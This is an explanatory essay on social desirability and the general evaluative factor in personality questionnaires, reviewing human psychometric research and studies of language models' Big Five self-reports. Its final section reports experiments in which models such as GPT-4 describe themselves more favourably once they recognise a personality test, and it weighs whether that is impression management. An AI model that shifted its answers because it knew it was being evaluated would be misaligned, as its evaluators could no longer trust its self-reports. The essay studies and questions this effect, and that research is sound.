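# Social desirability and a general evaluative factor in the self-reports of aligned language models

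## How personality questionnaires are scored and how traits are found in the answers

Language models that companies train to be helpful assistants tend to describe themselves on personality questionnaires as agreeable, conscientious and calm. People also tend to do this when a good impression matters. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding, which means choosing answers because they look good, whether or not they describe the respondent. If some models do this more than others, their scores on every flattering trait could rise and fall together along a single good-versus-bad dimension, called a general evaluative factor. Psychologists still dispute whether the one in human personality ratings means anything. Research on language models borrows these ideas, along with methods and vocabulary, from psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological characteristics.

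### Five traits and a five-point scale

Most of this research uses the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe human personality. Each trait covers several narrower tendencies, called facets. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) introduced a 60-item questionnaire with three facets per trait. The table pairs these facets with sample items from the Mini-IPIP, a 20-item questionnaire that appears in OpenStax's *Big Five Scale description*.

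| Trait | Facets in the BFI-2 | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity, creative imagination | Have a vivid imagination |
| Conscientiousness | organization, productiveness, responsibility | Get chores done right away |
| Extraversion | sociability, assertiveness, energy level | Am the life of the party |
| Agreeableness | compassion, respectfulness, trust | Sympathize with others' feelings |
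| Neuroticism | anxiety, depression, emotional volatility | Have frequent mood swings |

Soto and John call Neuroticism "Negative Emotionality", and some questionnaires reverse the scale and measure Emotional Stability instead. Neuroticism is the only one of the five traits on which a low score is flattering.

The respondent rates each statement from 1 to 5. In the copy of the BFI-2 that UC San Diego hosts, 1 means "disagree strongly", 3 is neutral and 5 means "agree strongly". Agreeing with a forward-keyed statement raises the trait score, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed statement lowers it. Before adding up the answers, the scorer subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4.

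Here are four Agreeableness items from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection, with invented answers:

| Item | Keying | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am interested in people | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Have a soft heart | forward | 5 | 5 |
| Take time out for others | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Insult people | reverse | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

The total is 17 out of 20, or 4.25 per item. A scorer who forgot to flip the last answer would get 15, and the respondent would lose points for denying that they insult people. Soto and John gave every BFI-2 scale equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so that a habit of answering in one direction, such as agreeing with everything, cancels out of the total.

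A researcher testing a language model can send each item in a fresh conversation, or send all of them in one conversation where the earlier answers stay visible. This choice rarely arises when testing people. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used both methods in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*.

### What a correlation registers

A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to +1, how closely two scores move together across a group of respondents. At +1 the two scores rise together perfectly, at 0 neither helps predict the other, and at −1 one falls perfectly as the other rises. Human Big Five scores correlate weakly. Among the 1,000 people in Soto and John's internet sample, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness correlated at .28, Extraversion and Neuroticism at −.34, and Openness and Conscientiousness at −.02. The average correlation between traits,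 ignoring signs, was .20.

The correlation depends only on each respondent's distance from the group average on each trait. If training raises every model's Agreeableness and Conscientiousness by half a point, both averages rise, but each model stays the same distance from them and the correlation doesn't change. This holds as long as no scores reach the top of the scale. Once scores pile up near 5, the differences between respondents shrink. If training instead raises both traits a lot in some models and only a little in others, the first group ends up high on both traits, the second ends up lower on both, and a correlation appears. A group of models can therefore describe themselves very favorably on average and still show no general evaluative factor, because only differences between models in how favorably they answer can produce one.

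### From correlations to factors

A factor is an unobserved dimension that researchers infer from scores that go together. A loading says how strongly one item or trait score depends on the factor. In the simplest case there is a single factor, and every standardized score has two parts:

score = loading × factor + remainder

If the remainders have nothing to do with the factor or with one another, the correlation between any two scores has to equal the product of their loadings. That gives a way of checking whether one factor is enough. In this invented table, with Neuroticism flipped into Emotional Stability so that high is good throughout, it is:

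| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .72 | | |
| Emotional Stability | .63 | .56 | |
| Extraversion | .54 | .48 | .42 |

Loadings of .9 for Agreeableness, .8 for Conscientiousness, .7 for Emotional Stability and .6 for Extraversion reproduce every cell: .9 × .8 is .72, .7 × .6 is .42, and so on. Compare this one:

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional Stability |
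|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .72 | | |
| Emotional Stability | .00 | .00 | |
| Extraversion | .00 | .00 | .42 |

A single factor cannot produce these correlations. Agreeableness must have a nonzero loading to correlate .72 with Conscientiousness, and Extraversion must have one to correlate .42 with Emotional Stability. The product of those two loadings would then be nonzero, but the table shows a correlation of zero between Agreeableness and Extraversion. Two unrelated factors, one for each pair, fit the table.

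Real tables are noisier, and researchers have to decide how many factors to keep. They often use principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. It builds weighted sums of the scores, called components, each capturing as much of the remaining variation as possible. Soto and John applied it to the 15 facet scores of their internet sample. The first five components captured 4.05, 2.16, 1.90, 1.60 and 1.32 facets' worth of variance, and the sixth only 0.56. The drop after the fifth component suggests keeping five, and each facet loaded most strongly on the component for its own trait. Even with five clear traits, the first component captured 27% of the variance (4.05 of 15). A large first component is therefore weak evidence for a single dimension until the rest of the structure is known.

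That 27% is a share of variance, the proportion of the variation in a set of scores that one factor or component accounts for. The factor in the one-factor table above accounts for 57.5%, the average of its four squared loadings.

Such percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of different totals in different studies. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47.1% of the variance. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores. The two results are compatible, because one dimension could easily dominate the differences between models even if those differences are a small part of the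 total variation. Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and then rescaled the scores so that every questionnaire had the same spread. Their 47.1% is therefore a share of the differences between models alone, however small those were before rescaling, whereas the 3% is the share of all the variation that those differences make up.

Researchers also want the items of a single scale to agree with one another, a property called internal consistency. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r, its standardized form is

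alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Four items that correlate at .40 on average give an alpha of .73. Twelve such items give .89, so adding items alone can raise alpha considerably. The 12-item trait scales of the BFI-2 reached .83 to .90 in the internet sample.

A scale can have a high alpha without measuring the trait it is named after. When Sühr and colleagues had two models answer as a series of described characters, the average alpha was .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2, compared with .87 for people, yet neither model's answers separated cleanly into five traits. A general evaluative factor would produce this pattern, because it would make the items within each scale correlate with each other and the five scales correlate as well.

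When traits correlate, researchers can repeat the factor analysis on trait scores instead of items. A factor found this way is called a higher-order factor. The BFI-2 has three layers, with items grouped into facets and facets into traits, and a general evaluative factor would add a fourth above them. This factor would explain little if the traits correlated only weakly, but if the correlations were close to 1, the separate traits would be nearly redundant.

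### Whose answers correlate

Two traits can correlate only across a population, which in human research is a sample of people. For language models, the population could be at least four things: different models, personas played by one model, repeated runs of one model, or edited versions of one model.

When the respondents are different language models, the choice of models matters a great deal. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes how developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and produces a base model. Post-training, or alignment training, then adapts the base model to follow instructions and fit human values, typically with hand-written examples or human ratings of its answers. A model that has gone through both stages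 is called an aligned model.

The same scales can behave differently in base and post-trained models. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave models one scale of distress, loss of control and other things that assistants usually deny, and another of warmth, meaning and absorption. Across 82 base models, the two scales correlated at .52 and a single factor covered both. Across 101 post-trained models, the correlation was .30 and two factors emerged. These positive correlations do not fit a good-versus-bad dimension, on which claims of warmth should go with denials of distress. A habit of agreeing with items accounts for much of the positive correlation. The base models also answered in a different format and less consistently, so training may not fully explain the difference between the groups.

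Mixing base and aligned models in one sample can also create correlations between traits that are unrelated within each group. For example, two traits might be uncorrelated within each group, with a standard deviation of half a point, while aligned models average 1.5 points higher on both. In a sample with equal numbers of base and aligned models, the traits would correlate at about .69, entirely because of the gap between the groups. A shift shared by all models would not affect the correlation.

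A persona is a description of a character that a model is told to answer as. With a few hundred personas, a single model can simulate a population of respondents. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) put one person's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and had the model fill in the other questionnaires as that person, repeating this for 272 people. Correlations across personas describe how traits go together in the characters a model can play. A model's answers might separate five traits across its personas even if the model describes itself very favorably on all five.

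Of these populations, repeated runs of a single model vary the least. A model usually picks its words with some randomness, so in principle it could score higher on agreeableness in one run than in another, and one could check whether its conscientiousness score rises too. Sühr and colleagues tried this without personas at three settings of randomness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave identical answers to most items every time, which left too little variation for a factor analysis.

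The last option is to edit one model many times and treat the edited versions as the respondents. An edit is any intervention meant to change one trait, and there are three main kinds:

- Prompting puts an instruction or some examples in front of the conversation and leaves the model itself unchanged.
- Fine-tuning continues the training and changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning it produces its own answers and a score rewards the better ones.
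- Activation steering leaves the weights alone and shifts the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), for example, researchers use it to move models toward a chosen personality trait.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompting and fine-tuning to push models toward each of 24 traits, then measured the other traits as well. Their factor analysis found three clusters of traits that accounted for about half of the variance. In this study, a correlation means that edits which raise one trait also tend to raise another. This is closer to a causal claim than a comparison of finished models can give, but traits that correlate strongly across models may not do so across edits. The traits were not the Big Five, and an AI judge scored them from the models'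 written responses instead of from questionnaire ratings.

The most direct evidence on how aligned models describe themselves comes from comparing different models, and it is mixed. Zierahn and colleagues found little variation between models, and four of the five traits correlated at .92 or more, which is far higher than anything in human data and close to what a single factor would produce. But the 25 models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) varied widely on all of the Big Five. These results leave open whether aligned models differ on five traits or mainly on how good they say they are.

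## The good-versus-bad dimension in human personality ratings

Psychologists have worried since the 1950s that personality questionnaires measure how good people say they are as much as what they are like. The encyclopedia article *Social-desirability bias* traces the idea to the psychologist Allen Edwards. In 1953 Edwards had one group of college students rate how desirable traits were, then checked how often a second group of students said they had them. The two measures correlated at .87. Edwards later extended the comparison to 2,804 statements.

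This correlation is calculated across statements rather than people. The average student claims flattering traits more often than unflattering ones, which may be because students flatter themselves, or because most really are fairly honest and friendly, since families and schools work hard to instill the traits that a society finds desirable. The correlation doesn't show whether some students lean toward desirable answers more than others do. Edwards took up these individual differences in a 1957 book, *The Social Desirability Variable in Personality Assessment and Research*. In *Desirability Judgments and Inventory Responses in the Assessment of Personality*, Messick (1964) had 145 undergraduates rate the desirability of 54 statements and also answer them about themselves, to see how far judgments and answers reflected the same differences in personality.

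A small model connects the averages with the individual differences. Suppose every answer has one part that depends on the trait and another part equal to s × d. Here d is the desirability of the item, which is negative for an unflattering one, and s is the respondent's sensitivity to desirability. If everyone has the same s, desirable items get higher average ratings, as Edwards found, but no correlations between items result. If s varies between people and has nothing to do with their traits, it adds this amount to the covariance of any two items (their correlation before standardizing):

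d₁ × d₂ × variance of s

Ratings of two flattering items then rise and fall together, even if the items belong to different traits. Ratings of a flattering and an unflattering item move in opposite directions, and an item with a d of zero does neither. In *Social desirability in personality inventories*, Bäckström and Björklund (2013) explain the general evaluative factor in roughly this way, as the result of differences in how sensitive people are to the evaluative content of items. They also found that an item's average rating correlates moderately to strongly with its social desirability, so a test author can use average ratings to spot items that invite flattering answers.

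### Separating description from evaluation

Desirability is hard to remove from a questionnaire because most trait words describe and evaluate at the same time. In 1967 the psychologist Dean Peabody published a way of separating the two, using sets of four words like these:

| | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| Holds on to money | thrifty | stingy |
| Spends freely | generous | extravagant |

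A scale from "generous" to "stingy" mixes up what a person does with whether the rater approves. Using two scales, one from "thrifty" to "extravagant" and one from "stingy" to "generous", avoids this. Both run from holding on to money to spending it, but the favorable word is at the saving end of the first scale and the spending end of the second.

Suppose the scales run from +3 (holds on to money) to −3 (spends freely), and a friend rates someone +3 on thrifty–extravagant and +1 on stingy–generous. The descriptive part is half the sum, 2, and the evaluation is half the difference, +1. A critic who answers +1 and +3 gives the same description but an evaluation of −1, so the two agree about how this person handles money and disagree about whether it is good.

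In *Group Judgments In The Philippines* (1968), Peabody had Filipinos and Chinese people living in the Philippines rate their own group, each other, Americans and Japanese on 14 pairs of scales designed to separate evaluation from description. The two groups tended to disagree in their evaluations of each other but agree on the descriptions. Peabody later reexamined the available evidence in *Evaluative And Descriptive Aspects In Personality Perception* (1970) and concluded that, for many traits, evaluation and description matter about equally in how the traits go together.

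The method is limited because not every trait word has a counterpart with the opposite evaluation. It's easy to find a favorable word for someone who spends little, but much harder to find one for someone who is unreliable or cruel. In 1967, Peabody left out words without such counterparts, including adjectives about achievement and affiliation, which are close to what Conscientiousness and Agreeableness cover. Peabody didn't include those two groups until *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984).

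An evaluative dimension is also compatible with the Big Five. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, analyzed seven data sets with 57 scales chosen to represent common trait words, and found versions of the Big Five in all seven. They then transformed the three largest factors into general evaluation plus two descriptive dimensions. This changes the axes but not the data, like replacing north and east on a map with northeast and northwest, so the same ratings can be described either by the original traits or with a good-versus-bad axis.

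### Two factors above the five, and one above the two

Other researchers kept the Big Five and looked for higher-order factors above them. In 1997 John Digman analyzed 14 sets of Big Five correlations from 4,496 people, based on self-ratings, peer ratings and teachers' ratings of students. He found two higher-order factors, which he called alpha and beta. Colin DeYoung and colleagues later renamed them stability, which covers Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and low Neuroticism, and plasticity, which covers Extraversion and Openness. In 2007 Janek Musek proposed a single general factor of personality above both.

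The usual reference for how strongly the traits correlate is *The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010), a meta-analysis of 212 samples with a total of 144,117 people. The table gives the average correlations between traits, with Neuroticism reverse-scored as Emotional Stability and corrected values in parentheses.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
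|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .14 (.20) | | | |
| Extraversion | .31 (.43) | .21 (.29) | | |
| Agreeableness | .14 (.21) | .31 (.43) | .18 (.26) | |
| Emotional Stability | .12 (.17) | .32 (.43) | .26 (.36) | .26 (.36) |

The average correlation is .225 before correction and .31 after. The correction mostly makes up for noise, which weakens correlations. For Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, dividing .31 by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities (.76 and .81) gives .40, and a further adjustment for samples that vary too little raises it to .43.

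The correlations vary widely around these averages. For Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability, 80% of the corrected correlations should fall between .16 and .69, and for Openness and Conscientiousness between −.06 and .46. Park, Wiernik and colleagues (2020) found that the main reasons for such differences are who does the rating and which questionnaire they use. Comparing a language model's correlations with human ones therefore requires a sample of people who rated themselves on a similar questionnaire.

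In the table, the three stability traits correlate at .30 on average and the two plasticity traits at .31, but correlations between a stability trait and a plasticity trait average only .175. A single factor can't reproduce this pattern. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, fitted one factor to the raw correlations together with a measure of emotional ability. The loadings were .36 for Openness, .54 for Conscientiousness, .47 for Extraversion, .49 for Agreeableness and .52 for Emotional Stability. The product of the loadings for Openness and Extraversion implies a correlation of .17, well below the observed .31, and the product for Openness and Emotional Stability implies .19, above the observed .12. Two unrelated factors don't fit either, because they would make all the correlations between stability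 and plasticity traits zero, and the case for a general factor rests on those correlations averaging above zero.

Musek tested these options on 21 data sets in *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017). On the 2010 meta-analysis, using a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, two unrelated factors scored .73, a single factor .86, and two correlated factors .98. Adding a general factor above the two also gave .98. These last two models fit equally well because a factor above only two others has just one correlation to explain, which it can always do. Musek prefers the version with the general factor for consistency, since if correlated traits call for a higher factor, then so do correlated higher factors. That is reasonable, but the fit gives no evidence for it.

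The general factor's share of the variance depends heavily on how it is calculated. In the raw meta-analytic correlations, the first principal component accounts for 38% of the variance in the five scores, compared with 20% if the traits were unrelated. The single factor with the loadings above accounts for 23%, because factor analysis excludes variance specific to each trait. Musek gets 46% or 54% for the same meta-analysis, but as a share of only the variance the traits have in common. His two figures differ because he assumed two intermediate factors in one calculation and three in the other. In one of his other data sets, that choice changed the result from 6% to 39%. Musek concludes that the general factor is about as strong as *g*, the general factor in intelligence tests, but I would not rely on estimates that vary this much.

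### Whether the general factor is a trait or a bias

Both sides accept that the traits correlate. They disagree about whether the correlations have a common cause and, if so, whether that cause lies in how people behave or in how they rate personality.

The correlations might not need a common cause. Ashton, Lee and colleagues argued in 2009 that some facets belong to two traits. Enthusiasm, for example, is part of both Extraversion and Agreeableness, so enthusiastic people score higher on both, and the correlation would disappear once the analysis allowed for the overlap. Van der Linden and colleagues replied in 2017 that a general factor makes better theoretical sense, but they acknowledged that several statistical models can describe the same correlations, which means the correlations alone can't settle the matter.

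Those who see the general factor as a real trait usually call it social effectiveness. On this view, some people have learned or inherited a tendency to act in ways that others value, which pushes all five traits in the desirable direction. The main evidence is that scores on the general factor predict outcomes outside the questionnaire. In a separate study published with the 2010 meta-analysis, the scores predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance. In their 2017 review, van der Linden and colleagues add classmates' ratings of popularity, the number of new customers that salespeople attract, and arrests, and they question how faking good answers on a questionnaire could be related to how often someone is arrested.

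The opposing view starts from the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. A rater's overall good or bad impression of someone colors the rating of each separate quality, and this could also happen when people rate themselves. Comparing raters can test this. Suppose every trait loads .5 on a general factor, so that any two self-rated traits correlate at .25, close to the real average. If the factor is real and friends see it equally well, self-rated Agreeableness should also correlate at .25 with a friend's rating of the person's Conscientiousness. If each rater instead has a separate halo and the traits are otherwise unrelated, that correlation should be zero.

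Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, ran four analyses of this kind with a model that included both halo and Digman's two factors, alpha and beta. Different raters agreed moderately on alpha and beta, but halo was mostly unique to each rater. Bäckström and Björklund (2014), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, found a similar result with a different method. They isolated an evaluative factor from the differences between evaluative items and neutral versions of the same items. They found one such factor in self-ratings and another in peer ratings, but the two did not correlate.

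I think this is the strongest evidence against the general factor as a real trait, because other people should be able to see a tendency to make a good impression on them. It does not rule out the two higher-order factors, stability and plasticity. Ulrich Schimmack, who helped develop the halo model, acknowledges in the blog post *when personality psychologists are high* (2019) that DeYoung's multi-rater work in 2006 found evidence for both evaluative bias and these two factors. Schimmack describes the published model as a compromise reached after battles with DeYoung, who was a reviewer.

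### Rewriting the items

If the general factor comes from desirable wording, neutral wording should shrink it. In *Higher-order factors in a five-factor personality inventory* (2007), Martin Bäckström found a single higher-order factor in 2,019 people's answers to a 100-item questionnaire. In a subsample of 196 people, this factor correlated with a measure of social desirability. Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén then tested three questionnaires in *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability* (2009) and attributed almost all of the variance shared by the five traits to one such factor.

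Next they reworded the items of one questionnaire to make them more neutral. For instance, "Neglect my duties" might become "Put off some duties when something more interesting comes up" (an invented example). The same five factors still emerged from the reworded items. People low in social desirability answered the old and new items similarly, while people high in it changed their answers considerably more. The s × d model predicts this difference, because lowering d has little effect on someone whose s is already near zero. Researchers have since tried neutral or matched items on language models.

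Van der Linden and colleagues object that neutral wording may remove part of the trait along with the bias. If the general factor is social effectiveness, removing socially effective content from the items will shrink the factor. They also point out that these studies did not check whether the tendency to give desirable answers predicts anything in real life.

The objection can be tested, because a questionnaire that has lost real content should predict behavior less well. *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized* compared an original questionnaire with a neutral version. Traits measured by the neutral version correlated less with one another but predicted three sets of behaviors about as well. The original version's one advantage was that its scores tracked the desirability of the behaviors more closely. But people rated their own behavior, so a flattering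 self-image could have influenced both the personality scores and the outcomes. The study also does not answer the point about arrests. In *A less evaluative measure of Big Five personality*, Wood, Anglim and Horwood (2022) compared a less evaluative Big Five questionnaire on the same two properties, structure and criterion validity.

### What prediction can and cannot show

The evidence from arrests and sales also has a weakness, because a person's score on the general factor is a weighted sum of their five trait scores. If conscientious people do better at work, any sum that includes Conscientiousness will predict job performance to some extent, whether or not the five traits have a single cause. Van der Linden and colleagues anticipate this argument and cite a 2015 analysis in which the separate traits predicted job performance much less well, or not at all, once the researchers controlled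 for the general factor. That helps their case for job performance, but it can't show that what the traits share is social effectiveness rather than, for example, stability.

Reinout de Vries made a more specific version of the criticism in 2011, when he reanalyzed van der Linden's data on likeability and popularity among classmates and concluded that the supposed general factor was Extraversion. Van der Linden rejected the reanalysis in *The General Factor of Personality and peer-rated social status* (2011). The exchange did not cover the 212-sample meta-analysis.

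Emotional intelligence offers a cleaner test, because psychologists measure it in two ways. Trait measures ask people to describe their own emotional skills, while ability measures have them solve tasks, such as identifying emotions. Van der Linden and colleagues pooled 142 data sources with 36,268 people and found that the general factor correlated at .85 with trait measures but only .28 with ability measures. They interpret both correlations as evidence that the factor reflects social effectiveness. The gap seems to me to favor rating bias instead, since a favorable self-image would raise scores on both the personality and trait questionnaires but would not help anyone solve a task. However, a pure rating bias would not easily explain the .28 correlation.

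I think self-reports reflect both real differences in how well people function and a halo effect that other raters mostly don't share. The two are hard to separate in a total score, so the same general factor can predict arrests and still be a poor measure of any single trait.

### Deliberate and sincere self-flattery

If the general factor is a bias, it can arise even when people answer sincerely. In 1984 Delroy Paulhus divided socially desirable responding into impression management and self-deceptive enhancement. In impression management, people deliberately adjust their answers for an audience, as when a job applicant hides a bad temper. In self-deceptive enhancement, they believe an overly favorable picture of themselves, for example that they never make a bad decision. Anonymity should reduce impression management, but it gives self-deceived people no reason to answer differently.

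The halo in Big Five ratings seems to be at least partly sincere. Anusic and colleagues found that it correlated highly with an established measure of evaluative bias in self-ratings, and more strongly with self-esteem than with the Big Five ratings. Schimmack and Hyunji Kim (2019) treated halo as a positive illusion about oneself and asked whether it makes people happier. In ratings from 458 students and both of their parents, halo was only weakly related to well-being, which they measured by what all three raters agreed on.

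Scales meant to detect socially desirable responding can also give high scores to people who answer honestly. Such scales typically contain claims that sound too good to be true, such as never swearing or never telling a lie. Suppose that 20 people out of 100 never swear and say so, and that 10 of the other 80 falsely claim the same. Two-thirds of the people who make the claim are telling the truth. A psychologist who lowers the personality scores of all 30 to correct for faking will wrongly lower the scores of the 20 honest people.

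Someone who describes themselves as kind, reliable and calm may be managing an impression, may be mistaken, or may be right, and the answers can be identical in all three cases. Changing who will see the answers can expose impression management. Detecting an honest mistake requires other observers or a record of what the person did.

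## How language models shift their answers when they recognize a personality test

Researchers can test whether a language model changes its answers when it recognizes a personality test by varying how many items they show it at once. A single item such as "Make friends easily" could appear in many contexts, but twenty similar items in a row are obviously a personality test. If the model describes itself more favorably when it sees all twenty, one likely reason is that it recognized the test.

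Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave the first detailed demonstration that language models shift their answers when they recognize a personality test, in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (PNAS Nexus, December 2024). Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

### The batch-size experiment

Salecha and colleagues split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire from the IPIP into batches of 1 to 20 items. They started a new chat for every batch, so the model could see the other items in that batch but nothing from earlier batches. The instructions were similar to those people get, except that the model had to return exactly one number per item. They averaged the results over 30 trials.

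As the batches grew, GPT-4's scores moved in the flattering direction on all five traits. When the batch size rose from 1 question to 20, its Neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, and its scores on the other four traits rose by about 0.75 points. In human standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average, Neuroticism fell by 1.10 and the other traits rose by 1.22, for an average shift of 1.20. A person who started at the average and rose by 1.22 standard deviations would end up around the 89th percentile.

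The shift survived most attempts to remove it:

- Rewording the items by hand left it about the same size, so GPT-4 was not just repeating answers it had memorized for the exact wording.
- Shuffling all the items, shuffling them within each trait or keeping the original order made little difference.
- It persisted at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.
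- Reverse-keying every item cut it from 0.81 points to 0.38, while forward-keying every item left it at 0.76. A habit of agreeing may therefore contribute to the shift, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Salecha and colleagues found a Cronbach's alpha above .93 when they treated all 100 items as one scale, but this is weak evidence for a general evaluative factor. With that many items, an average correlation of only .12 between items is enough to produce an alpha of .93. The shift itself could also create the correlations if the calculation pooled runs with different batch sizes, because every trait would look better in the larger batches.

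### Eight models and a recognition test

The researchers then compared batches of 1 and 10 items across eight models. Separately, they tested whether the models could recognize that the items came from a personality survey. The table shows how often they did so after seeing five randomly chosen items, for the models whose figures are given in the paper's text.

| Model | Average shift, in points | In human standard deviations | Recognized the survey from five items |
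|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 | over 90% |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 | over 90% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 | over 90% (reported for "Claude 3") |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 45% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 | |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 | over 90% (reported for "Claude 3") |
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | |

Within each family, the larger or newer model shifted more. The averages ignore direction, so a value as small as Llama 2's doesn't show that all five of its traits shifted toward the socially desirable answer.

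Because the models shifted by different amounts, the batch size could change how strongly traits correlate across models, as well as how favorable the average model's scores are. The correlations could grow with the batch size, or shrink if models that already describe themselves favorably when given one item at a time have less room to shift.

The paper dates all its experiments between August 1 and December 1, 2023, which cannot be right for at least three of the models. Both Claude 3 models have version names ending in 20240229, for February 29, 2024, and Meta released Llama 3 that April. Perhaps the dates describe an earlier round of testing. The mistake doesn't change the results, but the version names are a better guide than the stated dates to which models the researchers tested.

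### Does recognition cause the shift?

Salecha and colleagues conclude that models adjust their answers when they infer that someone is evaluating them. Their best evidence comes from telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Its answers became more favorable even when the prompt contained only one item, so neighboring items could not have caused the shift. The shift was about as large as when GPT-4 saw five items without being told about the survey.

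Still, naming the test makes clear both that someone is evaluating the model and that the item calls for a self-description. GPT-4's single-item score for Neuroticism was 2.87, close to the neutral answer of 3. A model that answers 3 to everything scores 3 on every trait, whatever the keying. If GPT-4 tends to answer neutrally when an isolated item gives it little context, anything that clarifies the task should move its answers away from the midpoint, probably in the flattering direction, since developers train assistants to be friendly, reliable and calm. On this account, the larger batch brings out the model's usual self-description rather than replacing a franker one. An average near 3 can also come from a mixture of high and low answers, so testing this account requires the individual responses.

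Larger batches also let a model's answers influence one another, because the model writes them in sequence and each one depends on everything before it. After giving itself a 5 for keeping promises, it may be more likely to give itself a 1 for wasting time because the two answers are consistent.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found clear evidence that earlier items affect later ones. They asked models the items of a questionnaire one by one in a single conversation and repeated this with 250 different orders, setting the temperature to 0 to remove most of the randomness. Changing the order still changed the answers considerably, but only when the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation. This is compatible with Salecha and colleagues' finding that order made little difference to GPT-4's shift, because they measured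 the average shift, which can stay the same while individual answers change.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, used this influence deliberately. They had models predict how real people would answer social surveys, and put related questions in the same prompt so that later predictions could build on earlier ones. Across four surveys and four models, this was generally more accurate than asking one question per prompt. Part of the gain may come from the extra example answers that the questions in a batch shared. But the models were predicting other people's answers, so a batch can change a model's answers without any pressure on the model to look good.

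The position of an answer within its batch could help separate recognition from this carry-over. When GPT-4 writes the first answer in a batch of twenty, it has seen all twenty questions but answered none. If recognition is enough, the first answer should be as favorable as the last, whereas if earlier answers influence later ones, the answers should become more favorable further down the list. Salecha and colleagues have published the full conversations, so other researchers could check this.

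The comparison across models supports the recognition account less than Salecha and colleagues suggest. They write that recognition seems to go along with the size of the shift, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 fit that pattern. But Claude 3 also recognized the survey more than 90% of the time, and Opus shifted by only 0.62 standard deviations. If the 90% figure holds for Haiku too, the pattern is weaker still, since Haiku shifted by 0.29, less than the two models that recognized the survey only about half the time. The comparison is rough because the recognition figures are for five items and the shifts are for ten. Also, a model that can name the source of the items when asked may not use that knowledge while answering them.

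Recognition probably contributes to GPT-4's shift, since naming the test had an effect with a single item. It is unknown how much of the difference between the 1-item and 20-item results recognition explains.

### Recognizing, answering favorably and trying to impress

A model can recognize a personality test and answer it favorably without trying to look good. Recognizing the test means that the model can tell what the questions are for, and answering favorably means that its scores fall at the desirable end of each trait. Trying to look good would mean choosing answers for their effect on whoever reads them, which the batch-size experiment didn't measure.

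The researchers are careful with words that imply intention. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), coauthor Johannes Eichstaedt says that the models "catch on", and in PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, he and lead author Aadesh Salecha say that models "try" to appear more likable. Both expressions are in quotation marks in the articles. Eichstaedt suggests that the effect comes from training data in which people present themselves well and from human feedback that rewards likable behavior, although nobody taught the models how to answer personality surveys. This explanation does not require intention, but it is a guess, and Salecha says that the effect is hard to trace to a particular phase of training.

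If a model were trying to impress someone, its answers should depend on its audience. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, tested models playing described characters. One prompt set up a job interview and told the character to show its best self. Another set up a confidential counselling session and told the character to answer honestly. The researchers compared the answers under each prompt with those under a neutral one and counted how many of the changed answers moved in each direction.

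On a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, 71% of the changes in the job interview and 88% of those in the counselling session went toward reporting fewer such thoughts. Someone managing an impression would instead be expected to hide more from an employer than from a counsellor. However, the result rests on only 15 characters, and a mention of counselling may prompt a model to answer cautiously about suicide whatever the audience.

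The Big Five results are less informative. About 60% of the changes were upward in both settings, but higher Neuroticism also counts as upward. The measure is also the larger of the upward and downward shares, so chance alone tends to push it above 50%.

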